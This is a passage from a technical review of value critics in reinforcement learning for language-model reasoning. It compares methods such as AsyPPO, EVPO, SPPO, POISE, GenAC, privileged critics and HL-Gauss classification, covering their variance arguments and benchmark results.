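ByteDance did not release VAPO's code. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues at Tencent (2026) report that they could find no public implementation that reproduced VAPO's results, so they wrote their own and used it to train Qwen3-4B. The score rose quickly, then stopped improving after about 200 steps. The policy's entropy had fallen very fast, which means it had largely stopped trying alternatives. The loss on correct answers may have contributed, because it makes the policy more confident in what it already does. Yue and colleagues had also seen VAPO's entropy fall below DAPO's late in training, but without much harm to the score. The Tencent result suggests that the full recipe is less robust than three matching runs in one laboratory would imply, though it doesn't refute the original result, since the model was an eighth of the size.

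Gong and colleagues then kept only the length rule, with $\alpha=0.2$, and compared it with $\lambda=1$ on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from a pretrained critic and capped responses at 8,192 tokens. Averaged over four mathematics test sets, the length rule scored 38.9% and $\lambda=1$ scored 38.8%. The rule was 3.5 points ahead on the AMC contest problems and almost 4 points behind on AIME 2025. Most of VAPO's benefit may have come from moving away from $\lambda=0.95$, which would explain both the 15-point gain over $\lambda=0.95$ and the lack of a gain over $\lambda=1$.

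Hou and colleagues ran VAPO in a setting it was not designed for. Their system uses one response per prompt and trains on each response as soon as it is finished, so the policy may have changed several times while the response was being generated. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps, having reached 91.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.3% for their own method, which also uses a critic and a length-dependent λ. They attribute the collapse to VAPO's clipping rather than its critic, because the clipping let through too many tokens that the current policy would no longer have generated.

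The clearest independent support for the rule comes from the small test in which Qi and colleagues found no benefit from training the critic beforehand. They tracked the model's score on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME score soon peaked and then declined. With $\lambda=1$, the model learned more slowly but its score did not decline in this way. The length rule with $\alpha=0.4$ learned faster than $\lambda=1$ and avoided most of the decline. With this $\alpha$, an 8,000-token response gets a $\lambda$ of 0.9997, so this test, like VAPO's own, compared the rule with a much lower constant, not one of similar size.

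## Relying less on the token-level critic (October 2025 to May 2026)

With $\lambda=1$, even an inaccurate critic can't bias the policy gradient, but it can add noise, and a critic as large as the policy uses a lot of memory. Between October 2025 and May 2026, four groups kept $\lambda$ at 1 and tried to rely less on the critic. One made it smaller, one turned it off when it seemed to do harm, and two replaced it with a single prediction per prompt. Others tried to improve the critic instead, for example by letting it reason in words before giving a value.

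### Two small critics instead of one large one

A critic built from a pretrained language model may not need to be as large as the policy, because the model can already interpret text. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen3 base models in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO). A critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but by less than a critic of the policy's own size. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse rewards and the small model's unfamiliarity with the long reasoning that larger models write. The gap grew with the size of the policy. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could train an 8-billion-parameter policy but could not reliably train a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a 4-billion-parameter critic.

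Averaging several critics is an old way to get better estimates, but it works only if they make different mistakes. If two critics have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two critics halves the variance of their errors if those errors are unrelated, but leaves it unchanged if they are identical. In older reinforcement learning, critics start from different random weights, whereas two critics copied from one pretrained model start with different value heads but are otherwise the same. When Liu and colleagues trained two such critics on the same data, their predictions stayed nearly identical, so averaging them helped little.

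AsyPPO therefore gives the critics different data. The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, and each critic trains on a different half of them. The abstract describes separate sets of prompts, but both critics train on every prompt. Liu and colleagues chose not to divide the prompts because critics trained on different prompts could disagree erratically, which in extreme cases might make the policy collapse.

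Each critic now learns from half as much data, so it isn't obvious that the split should help. It may help by reducing a bias in the policy gradient, which arises because the pseudocode updates both critics before computing advantages for the same responses. With the split, only one of the two critics has trained on any given response, so their average is affected about half as much. It is unclear whether the code follows the same order.

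### Using the critics' disagreement

AsyPPO also measures how far apart the two critics' predictions are at each token and sets the advantage to zero for the 20% of tokens where they are closest. Liu and colleagues argue that critics agree on common states with predictable outcomes, where the policy has little left to learn. In one training batch, most states where the critics disagreed little also had a small policy gradient. When each response was used for four updates, masking the tokens with the closest predictions raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's average score by about 6 points.

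The second use is in the entropy term, a bonus in the loss that keeps the policy's next-token choices varied. AsyPPO leaves out of this term the 20% of tokens where the critics' value estimates differ most, on the view that such tokens have little to do with the outcome. The tokens it removed most often were adjectives, adverbs and stray symbols. Training with this filter scored about 7 points higher than training with an ordinary entropy bonus, which could make training collapse.

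These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because they treat wide disagreement between the critics as a sign that a token is informative for the advantage but irrelevant for the entropy bonus. Agreement is also weak evidence that a token is unimportant. If both critics predict 0.5 just before the policy chooses between a right and a wrong method, AsyPPO masks the most important token in the response. The experiments support masking as a way to avoid overfitting when training reuses data, but they don't show that critic disagreement identifies the tokens that matter.

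With training on 5,000 problems, AsyPPO beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 points for the 8-billion and 14-billion ones. It lowered peak memory by 20% and shortened each training step by about 20 seconds, from roughly 800 seconds. Larger critics kept improving the results, but adding more than two critics did not help as much.

The conference version by Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) adds tests on other models and tasks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.8% with AsyPPO and 19.2% with PPO over six mathematics benchmarks. On a programming benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.2% with AsyPPO and 49.7% with PPO. The 14-billion-parameter policy scored 61.3% with AsyPPO and 54.8% with VAPO in its default configuration. Masking and filtering alone added several points in some runs, so these margins are weak evidence of how much better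 the averaged values were.

Liu and colleagues report that the critics gave favourable values to states that GPT-4o had labelled as containing verification, backtracking and similar habits, and they present this as evidence that the critics judge reasoning. However, such habits may be more common in responses that succeed anyway. The paper does not compare the critics' values with Monte Carlo values, a comparison that would have distinguished between the two explanations.

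### When a critic adds more noise than it removes

A baseline reduces noise only if it is accurate enough. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the required accuracy in *EVPO* and found that explained variance shows whether a baseline meets it.

Suppose the alternative to the critic is the average reward of the batch, used as the baseline for every token. Three variances matter. Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of the true values across the states in the batch, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $\sigma_N^2$ the variance in outcomes that remains even when the true value is known. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages have variance

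$$\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2\ \text{ (batch average)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma_e^2+\sigma_N^2\ \text{ (critic)}$$

The critic is the better choice when its errors vary less than the true values do. Nobody can observe either quantity, but substituting both expressions into the definition of explained variance gives

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2}=\frac{\sigma_V^2-\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

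The denominator is positive, so the sign of the explained variance shows which baseline is less noisy. EVPO (explained variance policy optimization) computes the explained variance at every training step, then subtracts the critic's predictions if it is above zero and the average reward otherwise. Pan and colleagues treat the choice as a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy estimates, and show that a weighted mix of the two baselines would be even better. But the best weights depend on the unknown true values, so EVPO switches between the baselines instead.

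In the earlier example, the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so $\sigma_V^2=0.16$ and $\sigma_N^2=0.09$.

| Standard deviation of the critic's errors | Explained variance | Noise with critic | Noise with average | EVPO subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.25 | critic's value |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | critic's value |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | average reward |
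| 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.34 | 0.25 | average reward |

EVPO's choice of baseline depends heavily on which responses are used to compute explained variance. The preliminary experiment pools all 128 attempts in an update, but the pseudocode computes explained variance separately for each prompt. Consider a critic that predicts every prompt's success rate exactly and never changes its prediction during a response. Its explained variance is 0.64 over the pooled batch but zero within any one prompt, where its prediction is constant. The per-prompt version of EVPO would therefore replace a perfect prompt-level baseline with a noisy average of a few responses. This version is a harder test because a critic can pass it only by distinguishing between responses to the same prompt.

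With pooling, the rule can have the opposite problem of keeping a critic that is less accurate than GRPO's baseline. Pan and colleagues state that EVPO is never noisier than the better of PPO and GRPO, but GRPO subtracts a separate average for each prompt, not one for the whole batch. In the example, the average of eight other responses to the same prompt has an error variance of about 0.01, yet EVPO would keep a critic whose error variance is 0.09.

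Constant errors don't affect explained variance, so EVPO would also keep a critic whose predictions are all one point too low. This offset adds a lot of noise to the gradient unless the implementation re-centres the advantages.

### How EVPO did in practice

Pan and colleagues first studied ordinary PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For about 150 steps, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero, the gradients were large, and the success rate was low and unstable. PPO learned faster when they used the average reward for the first 50 steps, or when they trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand.

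They then added random noise to a converged critic on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes. Performance fell steadily as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.3 to 10, and collapsed completely at 10. This supports the view that critic noise hurts performance, but it doesn't show a sharp drop where explained variance crosses zero. With rewards of about 0 or 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 already pushes explained variance far below zero, and the policy hadn't completely collapsed at that level.

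The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters, or 7 billion for mathematics. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product. The figures are the best validation success rates in percent.

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
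| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

EVPO came first on every task, with a large lead on Sokoban. The mathematics result is much weaker evidence, because the test had only 32 problems, each attempted 16 times, so one problem is worth about 3 points. The PPO runs in the table also started with an untrained critic, although the same paper shows that training the critic beforehand helps.

Of the switching thresholds tested from −0.2 to 0.2, zero gave the best results. EVPO used the critic more often as training went on, except on FrozenLake, where it went back to the average from about step 80 as progress stalled.

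The critic clearly helped in the games, where PPO did about twice as well as GRPO on Sokoban and more than twice as well on FrozenLake. On mathematics, the two methods were level. In the games, a short description of the board gives the whole state and similar boards recur often, but neither is true of long mathematical responses.

### One value per prompt

*SPPO* (April 2026) goes further and drops intermediate values altogether. It treats the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action, which turns the task into what reinforcement-learning researchers call a contextual bandit. The critic reads the prompt and predicts the probability of a correct answer, and every token gets the same advantage:

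$$A=R-V_\phi(x)$$

GRPO's advantage has almost the same form, but GRPO has to sample a group of responses to each prompt to estimate the success rate. SPPO's critic estimates it using what it has learned from other prompts, so one response per prompt is enough.

The paper bases its argument against token-level critics on a plot in which a PPO critic's predictions for right and wrong responses separate only late in the response. Once the prediction approaches the actual reward, the advantage shrinks towards zero, so PPO gives the last tokens much less weight than the earlier ones, whereas SPPO weights all tokens equally.

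With a correct critic, this shrinkage is desirable, because tokens written after the outcome is settled can't change it. The paper also attributes PPO's trouble to the bias of GAE over long responses, but its own PPO runs use $\lambda=1$, which has no such bias. If the critic's predictions are flat until the end, PPO and SPPO should give most tokens nearly the same advantage. Noise in the token-level predictions is a more likely reason for any difference between them.

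The experiments used two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| Token-level PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO, 1.5-billion critic | – | 58.6 |

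With the smaller model, PPO's performance fell below its starting point, and the researchers stopped the run after 500 steps. Training PPO's critic with cross-entropy, the loss SPPO uses, didn't prevent the decline. With the larger model, PPO worked, and SPPO beat it by less than 2 points. SPPO reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster, mainly because it generates fewer responses. The small critic cut memory use by 12.8%, and its result suggests that judging how hard a prompt is takes less capacity than solving it.

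SPPO's critic wasn't very accurate even at this simpler task. On 200 prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with success rates measured over 64 attempts. The policy almost always or almost never solved most prompts, but the critic predicted about 0.8 for the easy ones and 0.5 for those it almost never solved. On a prompt the policy never solves, every response therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5, which is only noise. This crude baseline still did as well as GRPO, which suggests that these tasks don't need a very accurate one.

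SPPO also matched or beat PPO on five simulated control tasks that gave a single reward of 0 or 1 after 200 or 1,000 steps. PPO barely learned two of them, controlling a hopping robot and driving a car up a hill, so the trouble isn't limited to text. On those two tasks, each update used only eight attempts, which left the critic very few outcomes to learn from.

### Reading the baseline from the policy's own states

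The policy may already contain a good estimate of its chance of success. POISE, which Choi, Ahn and colleagues introduced in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (May 2026), reads out that estimate with a linear regression, called a probe. For Qwen3-4B, the probe predicts the success rate for a prompt from the policy's internal activations and three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. The activations come from one layer and are averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten tokens of the reasoning. The policy computes them during training anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

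Activations from the reasoning predicted a prompt's difficulty better than activations from the prompt alone. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with measured success rates, compared with 0.57.

POISE's probe computes a single baseline from the end of the reasoning and applies it to every token before that point, so computing a response's baseline from the response itself would bias the gradient. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and uses each to compute the other's baseline. When Choi and colleagues instead computed each baseline from the same response, the average score fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

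They also explain why a learned baseline can beat GRPO's without any token-level credit. If a batch has $B$ responses, with $m$ for each prompt, the variance of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. For an equally good baseline, it is best to take one response from each of many prompts. GRPO can't do this because it needs the group to compute the baseline.

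In tests of prediction alone, the probe had lower error than a prompt-level critic like SPPO's in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Both were trained on only 4,096 examples, which may be too few for a full-sized critic, and the critic received only the prompt as input.

Choi and colleagues then compared POISE with a version of PPO that had a full-sized token-level critic. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 50.1% with POISE, 49.3% with PPO, and 47.5% with a version of POISE that used only the prompt. In a broader test, they trained on six domains and averaged scores across 17 benchmarks.

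| | DAPO | Token-level PPO | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 48.0 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

With each model, POISE's overall lead over PPO comes from a single domain. With Qwen3-4B, POISE was almost 9 points ahead on the two logic benchmarks, but PPO was slightly ahead on the average of the other fifteen, which include mathematics and code. With OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the whole lead comes from the two science benchmarks. The overall result is better described as a tie, with POISE using much less compute. PPO also beat DAPO with both models, so its critic was a useful baseline.

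### What a tie with a prompt-level baseline means

If one number per prompt works as well as a separate value for every token, these tasks may not need token-level credit, or the critics may have failed to supply it. The comparisons with SPPO and POISE can't show which explanation is right, largely because PPO ran with $\lambda=1$ in both.

At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, so even a perfect one can only reduce noise. If every token resolves an equal share of the uncertainty, the variance of $R-V^\pi(s_t)$ falls linearly from its full value at the first token to zero at the last. Averaged over the response, a perfect token-level critic would then leave half the variance that a perfect prompt-level baseline leaves, which reduces variance about as much as doubling the number of responses. If the outcome stays uncertain until the last few hundred tokens, the gain is close to zero.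 A real critic also makes errors, which could easily cancel a gain of this size.

Some evidence suggests that finer credit assignment would help. In *VinePPO*, more accurate step values produced better models, although the solutions were short. When Liu and colleagues added rewards for individual steps, using a separate model trained to judge them, PPO's score rose from 78.3 to 81.5 and AsyPPO's from 83.6 to 84.9. These gains suggest that a single final reward leaves room for improvement, but they may partly reflect the judging model's outside knowledge.

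The evidence that the critics didn't supply such credit is a little stronger. *SPPO* plots ten more problems, chosen at random, and the predictions for right and wrong responses again overlap until near the end. Direct tests of values within a response came later in 2026.

A cleaner experiment would train one token-level critic and use it once with its prediction at every token and once with its first prediction held fixed for the whole response. Equal scores would show that changes in the critic's predictions within a response added nothing at that $\lambda$. Repeating the experiment with $\lambda$ below 1 would show whether the policy can learn from those changes when the advantage depends on them.

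## Critics that reason, see extra information or predict distributions (April to August 2026)

The critics described so far turn a partial response into a value in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network's layers. Better starting points, targets and $\lambda$ settings can't help much if the network can't compute the value that way, or if it lacks information that would make the task easier. In 2026, researchers began to change the critic itself. Some had it write out its reasoning first, some gave it the correct answer, and some had it predict a probability for each of many small ranges of value instead of a single number.

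### The argument from complexity

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that some value functions are too complex for any critic that answers in one pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass. This limits it to TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

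In 2024, Guhao Feng and Han Zhong constructed decision processes whose optimal values are as hard to compute as the hardest problems in P. If P contains problems that one-pass transformers can't solve, then no one-pass transformer can represent those value functions, whatever its size. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can represent them, because each token it writes adds another pass.

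This worst-case result is weak evidence about ordinary mathematics problems. Feng and Zhong designed their decision processes to be hard, and their result concerns the values of the best policy, whereas PPO's critic estimates the current policy's values. PPO can also work with approximate values. The result describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't establish whether a particular network fails at 8,000 tokens. A partial chain of thought also contains many intermediate steps, which the critic can use instead of computing them itself.

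Still, judging a partial solution can be as hard as finishing it. In Sudoku, an entry may break no rule yet make the puzzle unsolvable, and a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to detect the mistake.

Shan and colleagues also tested the argument by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and training ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its values, using ten random seeds for each size. They measured the critics' accuracy against the average reward of 16 continuations from each of 14,190 states. Larger critics were no more accurate than smaller ones, as expected from the argument.

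However, accuracy varied sharply between seeds. The limit on what a network can represent is the same for every seed, so a run that does much worse than another has failed to learn something the network could represent. Li and colleagues later improved a one-pass critic just by applying its loss to fewer states. Both findings suggest that training is at least part of the problem.

### Writing out reasoning before giving a value

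In Shan and colleagues' method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), the critic is a language model that keeps its ordinary text output. It reads the problem and a partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which becomes a value between 0 and 1. It does this once per segment of about 120 tokens, and all tokens in a segment share the value.

A state's value depends on the policy as well as the text, since a strong model may recover from a position where a weak one usually fails. The critic's prompt therefore includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, along with an instruction to infer the policy's ability from the partial solution. With this prompt, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for GenAC's trained 8-billion-parameter critic, so being good at mathematics evidently isn't enough to predict how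 often another model will succeed.

The critic first learns to imitate reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about partial solutions. It then trains by reinforcement learning while the policy stays frozen. If it predicts $\hat v$ and the response earns $R$, its own reward is $1-(R-\hat v)^2$. For a state with success probability $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb E\big[1-(R-\hat v)^2\big]=1-p(1-p)-(p-\hat v)^2$$

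which is highest at $\hat v=p$, so the critic does best by reporting the true value. Training continues in the same way once the policy starts to change, and the success rate in the prompt is updated as well. Skipping the imitation stage raised the error only to 0.056, but the length of the critic's reasoning then fluctuated widely. Removing the information about the policy raised it to 0.058.

Shan and colleagues tested ranking by sampling several candidate segments for the same prompt and checking how often the critic gave its highest value to the best one, judged by 32 continuations of each. A critic can't do well on this test just by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

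| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The generative critic was clearly better, but even the ordinary critic beat guessing, whereas the critic in *VinePPO* barely did. As in that test, near-ties probably made 100% impossible.

The values themselves improved less. On problems like those in training, mean squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053, so a typical error shrank from about 0.26 to 0.23. On AIME 2024 the error halved, but a critic could achieve much of that reduction by recognizing which problems the policy almost never solves.

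The experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GenAC also changes the output format, the training objective and the states the critic trains on. A useful control would be a critic that also writes its value estimate as text, but without reasoning first.

### A small gain at twice the cost

Shan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. GenAC averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs of VC-PPO, which has an ordinary pretrained critic, scored 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%, and three runs of GRPO scored between 49.5% and 50.2%.

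GenAC's single run scored one point above VC-PPO's average and 0.7 points above its best run. The whole lead came from AIME 2024 and the AMC contest problems. On the other four benchmarks, GenAC was within half a point of VC-PPO's average.

The runs used $\lambda=1$, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, so a drop in the critic's value doesn't affect the advantage of the tokens that caused it. In one of the paper's examples, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution, but the update penalizes that segment no more than a correct segment that also started at 0.6.

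According to the paper, one GenAC iteration takes 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations as a PPO iteration and 3.8 times as many as a GRPO iteration. VinePPO with four continuations per segment would take 4.3 times as many as PPO. GenAC would take about 1.3 times as many as PPO if it scored a 4,000-token response at ten points instead of 33.

GenAC should scale better with response length than VinePPO, because its critic generates about 2.5 tokens per response token at any length, whereas VinePPO's sampled continuations get longer as responses do. This assumes that the critic processes each response once and reuses that computation for every score. If it processed each partial response separately, it would have to process about 1.7 million tokens for a 20,000-token response.

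### Giving the critic information the policy lacks

*Le Critique*, from Mistral AI and Mila, makes the value easier to compute by giving the critic privileged information, which the policy doesn't receive. This can be a reference answer, a solved puzzle, or the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. The critic is discarded after training, so the finished model doesn't need this information.

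With $\lambda=1$, the extra information leaves the policy gradient unbiased if that information is independent of the next token, given the text so far, because the critic's prediction is then still a valid baseline. A fixed answer and other independently sampled responses meet this condition, but later tokens of the same response, its reward and any feedback on it generally don't meet it.

*Le Critique* also computes a response's advantages before training the critic on it. *VASPO* (2026), which combines a privileged critic with self-distillation, trains the critic first. This can bias the gradient, as in AsyPPO's pseudocode, even though the extra information VASPO gives the critic is fixed in advance.

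*Le Critique* points out that extra information can't make the best possible predictor worse. The inputs it tested shouldn't make that predictor better either, because the prompt already determines the correct answer and, for a known policy, the other responses carry no further information about how this one will end. Any benefit must therefore come from making the value easier to compute or from showing the critic what the changing policy currently does. This supports Shan and colleagues' view that the computation is difficult, but not their stronger claim about what one pass can represent.

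The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in four settings:

| | Information for the critic | Ordinary critic compared with group average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym puzzles, one response per prompt | correct answer | not applicable |
| Reasoning Gym puzzles, eight responses | correct answer | better |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | three other responses and their rewards | slightly worse |
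| Sudoku, one cell per turn | completed grid | worse |

The privileged critic reached the highest reward in all four settings. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where it can compare the response with the completed grid instead of searching for a solution, and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses. The gains in explained variance were largest and smallest in the same two settings.

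These rewards are averages over two or three seeds on training tasks, so they don't show how well the policies generalize. Runs with a critic also used two more eight-GPU machines than runs with the group average. The comparison between the two critics is fairer because both had the same compute and training settings.

Qi and colleagues gave a critic the reference answer and measured held-out performance. With 1,460 training problems, the policy's AIME 2025 score rose faster than without the answer, but peaked and declined earlier. With 40,300 problems, the answer improved the score. On open-ended prompts, where a judge graded responses against a rubric, giving the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy.

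### The case for λ = 1 and a test against it

*Le Critique* sets $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic in all its main experiments, so any gain over an ordinary critic must come from less noise. The paper generally advises against a lower $\lambda$ for language models because it introduces bias.

A side experiment on Reasoning Gym complicates this advice. Training with either the ordinary or the privileged critic reached clearly higher rewards with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.999888 than with $\lambda=1$. This $\lambda$ is $0.4^{1/8192}$, so the first token of an 8,192-token response receives 40% of the final reward. If the critic were perfect and uncertainty resolved evenly over the response, this would reduce the standard deviation of the first token's advantage by about a third.

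That doesn't necessarily mean the policy learned from changes in value within responses. If the critic's predictions were flat, the lower $\lambda$ would simply give early tokens less weight than late ones, which might help by itself.

For cases where the critic is unreliable, *Le Critique* proposes TETHER, which mixes its prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}}+\rho\,V_\phi(s_t)$$

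The critic's weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and is then set to the value that would have best predicted the returns in earlier batches. If the two estimates make unrelated errors with variances $\sigma_B^2$ for the group and $\sigma_V^2$ for the critic, the best weight is $\rho=\sigma_B^2/(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_V^2)$, and the mixture is more accurate than either estimate. EVPO, by contrast, switches completely from one baseline to the other.

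TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, which included formal proofs. It beat the group average on two, matched it on CodeIO and fell short on Sudoku. Oddly, its final weight on the critic was highest on Sudoku, where using the critic alone had worked worst. *Le Critique* suggests that an inaccurate critic early in training had slowed the policy's learning, and that TETHER partly avoided this by starting from the group average.

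### Classification instead of squared error

*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the one-pass critic and its usual inputs but changes how it learns. The method, HL-Gauss, divides the interval from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 equal bins with centres $z_i$, and the critic outputs a probability $p_i$ for each. Training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and PPO receives the average value:

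$$L=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i,\qquad V_\phi(s)=\sum_i p_i z_i$$

The target probabilities $q_i$ form a narrow bell curve around the observed return, spread over two or three bins. The policy update stays the same and does not use the rest of the predicted distribution.

When rewards are 0 or 1, predicting the probability of success already minimizes expected squared error. The case for classification is that a network may get closer to that optimum in practice. Cross-entropy penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than errors of the same size near the middle of the range. Predicting 0.10 when the true value is 0.01 raises the expected loss about four times as much as predicting 0.59 when it is 0.50, whereas squared error treats both mistakes alike. Cross-entropy therefore gives a critic a stronger training signal to distinguish a nearly hopeless state from a merely difficult one.

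The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with $\lambda=1$ and tested it on five sets of contest problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. The one-hot version puts the whole target in the nearest bin, and the two-hot version splits it between the two nearest bins.

| | Average score (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no critic | 16.0 | 42.3 |
| Squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
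| Two classes, right or wrong | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| 101 bins, one-hot | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| 101 bins, two-hot | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.7 | 48.1 |

HL-Gauss did best on both measures, and it also beat squared error with Qwen3-4B-Base, by 17.2% to 15.3%. But it's hard to see why smoothing should matter so much. At $\lambda=1$ every return is 0 or 1, so the middle bins are never targets. All the classification critics have essentially the same ideal prediction, with probability $p$ near 1 and the rest near 0, so their differences must come from how easily the networks learn or from chance variation between runs. Slightly wider smoothing lowered the average to 17.0%, below the two-hot version, which makes me doubt the exact ranking.

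The mathematics results are weak evidence about long reasoning, because training capped responses at 3,072 tokens. The experiments with a code interpreter or a search engine allowed 16,384 tokens. In these, HL-Gauss scored 1.7 points higher than squared error with the interpreter and 2.2 points higher with search, but the token limit covered several turns of tool use rather than one unbroken chain of thought.

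*Start Classifying* also checked the critics at 7,680 points in AIME 2024 responses, using 256 continuations from each point. Among groups of similar predictions, the largest gap between predicted and actual success was 0.42 for the squared-error critic and 0.30 for the categorical critic, which is still large. Calibration improved most at states with less than a 50% chance of success, where the squared-error critic had been too optimistic.

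The paper gives too much weight to the balance between the average advantages of wrong and correct responses. These were −0.60 and +0.23 with squared error, and −0.47 and +0.46 with HL-Gauss, which the paper treats as healthier. Equal sizes don't by themselves show that a critic is accurate. A calibrated critic's advantages should average zero over *all* responses, so if a fraction $q$ of them succeed, the average advantage of wrong responses should be $q/(1-q)$ times the size of the average for correct ones. The two sizes should therefore be equal only when half the responses succeed.

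### Values within a response or across prompts

The evidence for these critics differs in how much it reveals about token-level credit:

| | Values within a response | Values across prompts and responses | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAC | ranking of segments for one prompt, plus an example | lower squared error | one point above VC-PPO on benchmarks |
| *Le Critique* | no direct test | higher explained variance | higher training reward |
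| HL-Gauss | one pair of worked examples | better calibration | 1.7 to 2.9 points on benchmarks |

Only GenAC's ranking test removes differences between prompts, but it compares alternative segments rather than successive states of one response. In the HL-Gauss example, the critic's value falls sharply when a solution wrongly excludes a valid case. This shows that a one-pass critic can react to a specific mistake, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

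Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) later tested privileged critics more directly in *Privy to the Foil*. Their critic usually reads one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt before judging a third. They compared changes in its predictions from one reasoning step to the next with changes in Monte Carlo values from 256 continuations. In the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the sample, the correlation was weak, at about 0.2, compared with nearly zero for an ordinary PPO critic.

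The policy improved much more than one might expect from that correlation. Averaged over five contest benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 50.3% with the privileged critic and 43.5% with ordinary PPO, and Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% and 47.9%. Qwen3-4B scored 45.6% when the critic saw only the correct answer, so the contrasting responses were more useful than the answer alone. These runs also used $\lambda=1$, so the gain came from a better baseline.

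## Training critics stably on large models (July to November 2026)

An accurate baseline matters most when each prompt gets only one response, because there is no group average to use instead. Researchers returned to critics in the second half of 2026 largely because they were training much larger models, often as agents that use tools over many turns, and sampling a group of responses to every prompt now required much more compute.

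### The cost of waiting for a group

GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response in the group is finished, so one slow response delays the whole group. If one response in ten takes far longer than the rest, a group of 8 contains at least one slow response 57% of the time, and a group of 16 does 81% of the time.

Many developers now train asynchronously to avoid leaving hardware idle, with some machines generating responses while others update the policy. Hou and colleagues explain that waiting for all of a prompt's responses is still a problem in this setup, because the finished ones sit in a queue while the policy keeps changing, and training eventually uses text from an outdated policy. With one response per prompt, training can use each response as soon as it is finished.

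Responses can also take a lot of compute and time to generate. The terminal agent in *T1* has 122 billion parameters and may make more than 300 tool calls on one task. Each batch takes hundreds of hours of sandbox time (time on isolated virtual machines), so sampling the same task eight times is hard to justify. In other settings, only one response is available, such as when a user reacts to a single reply.

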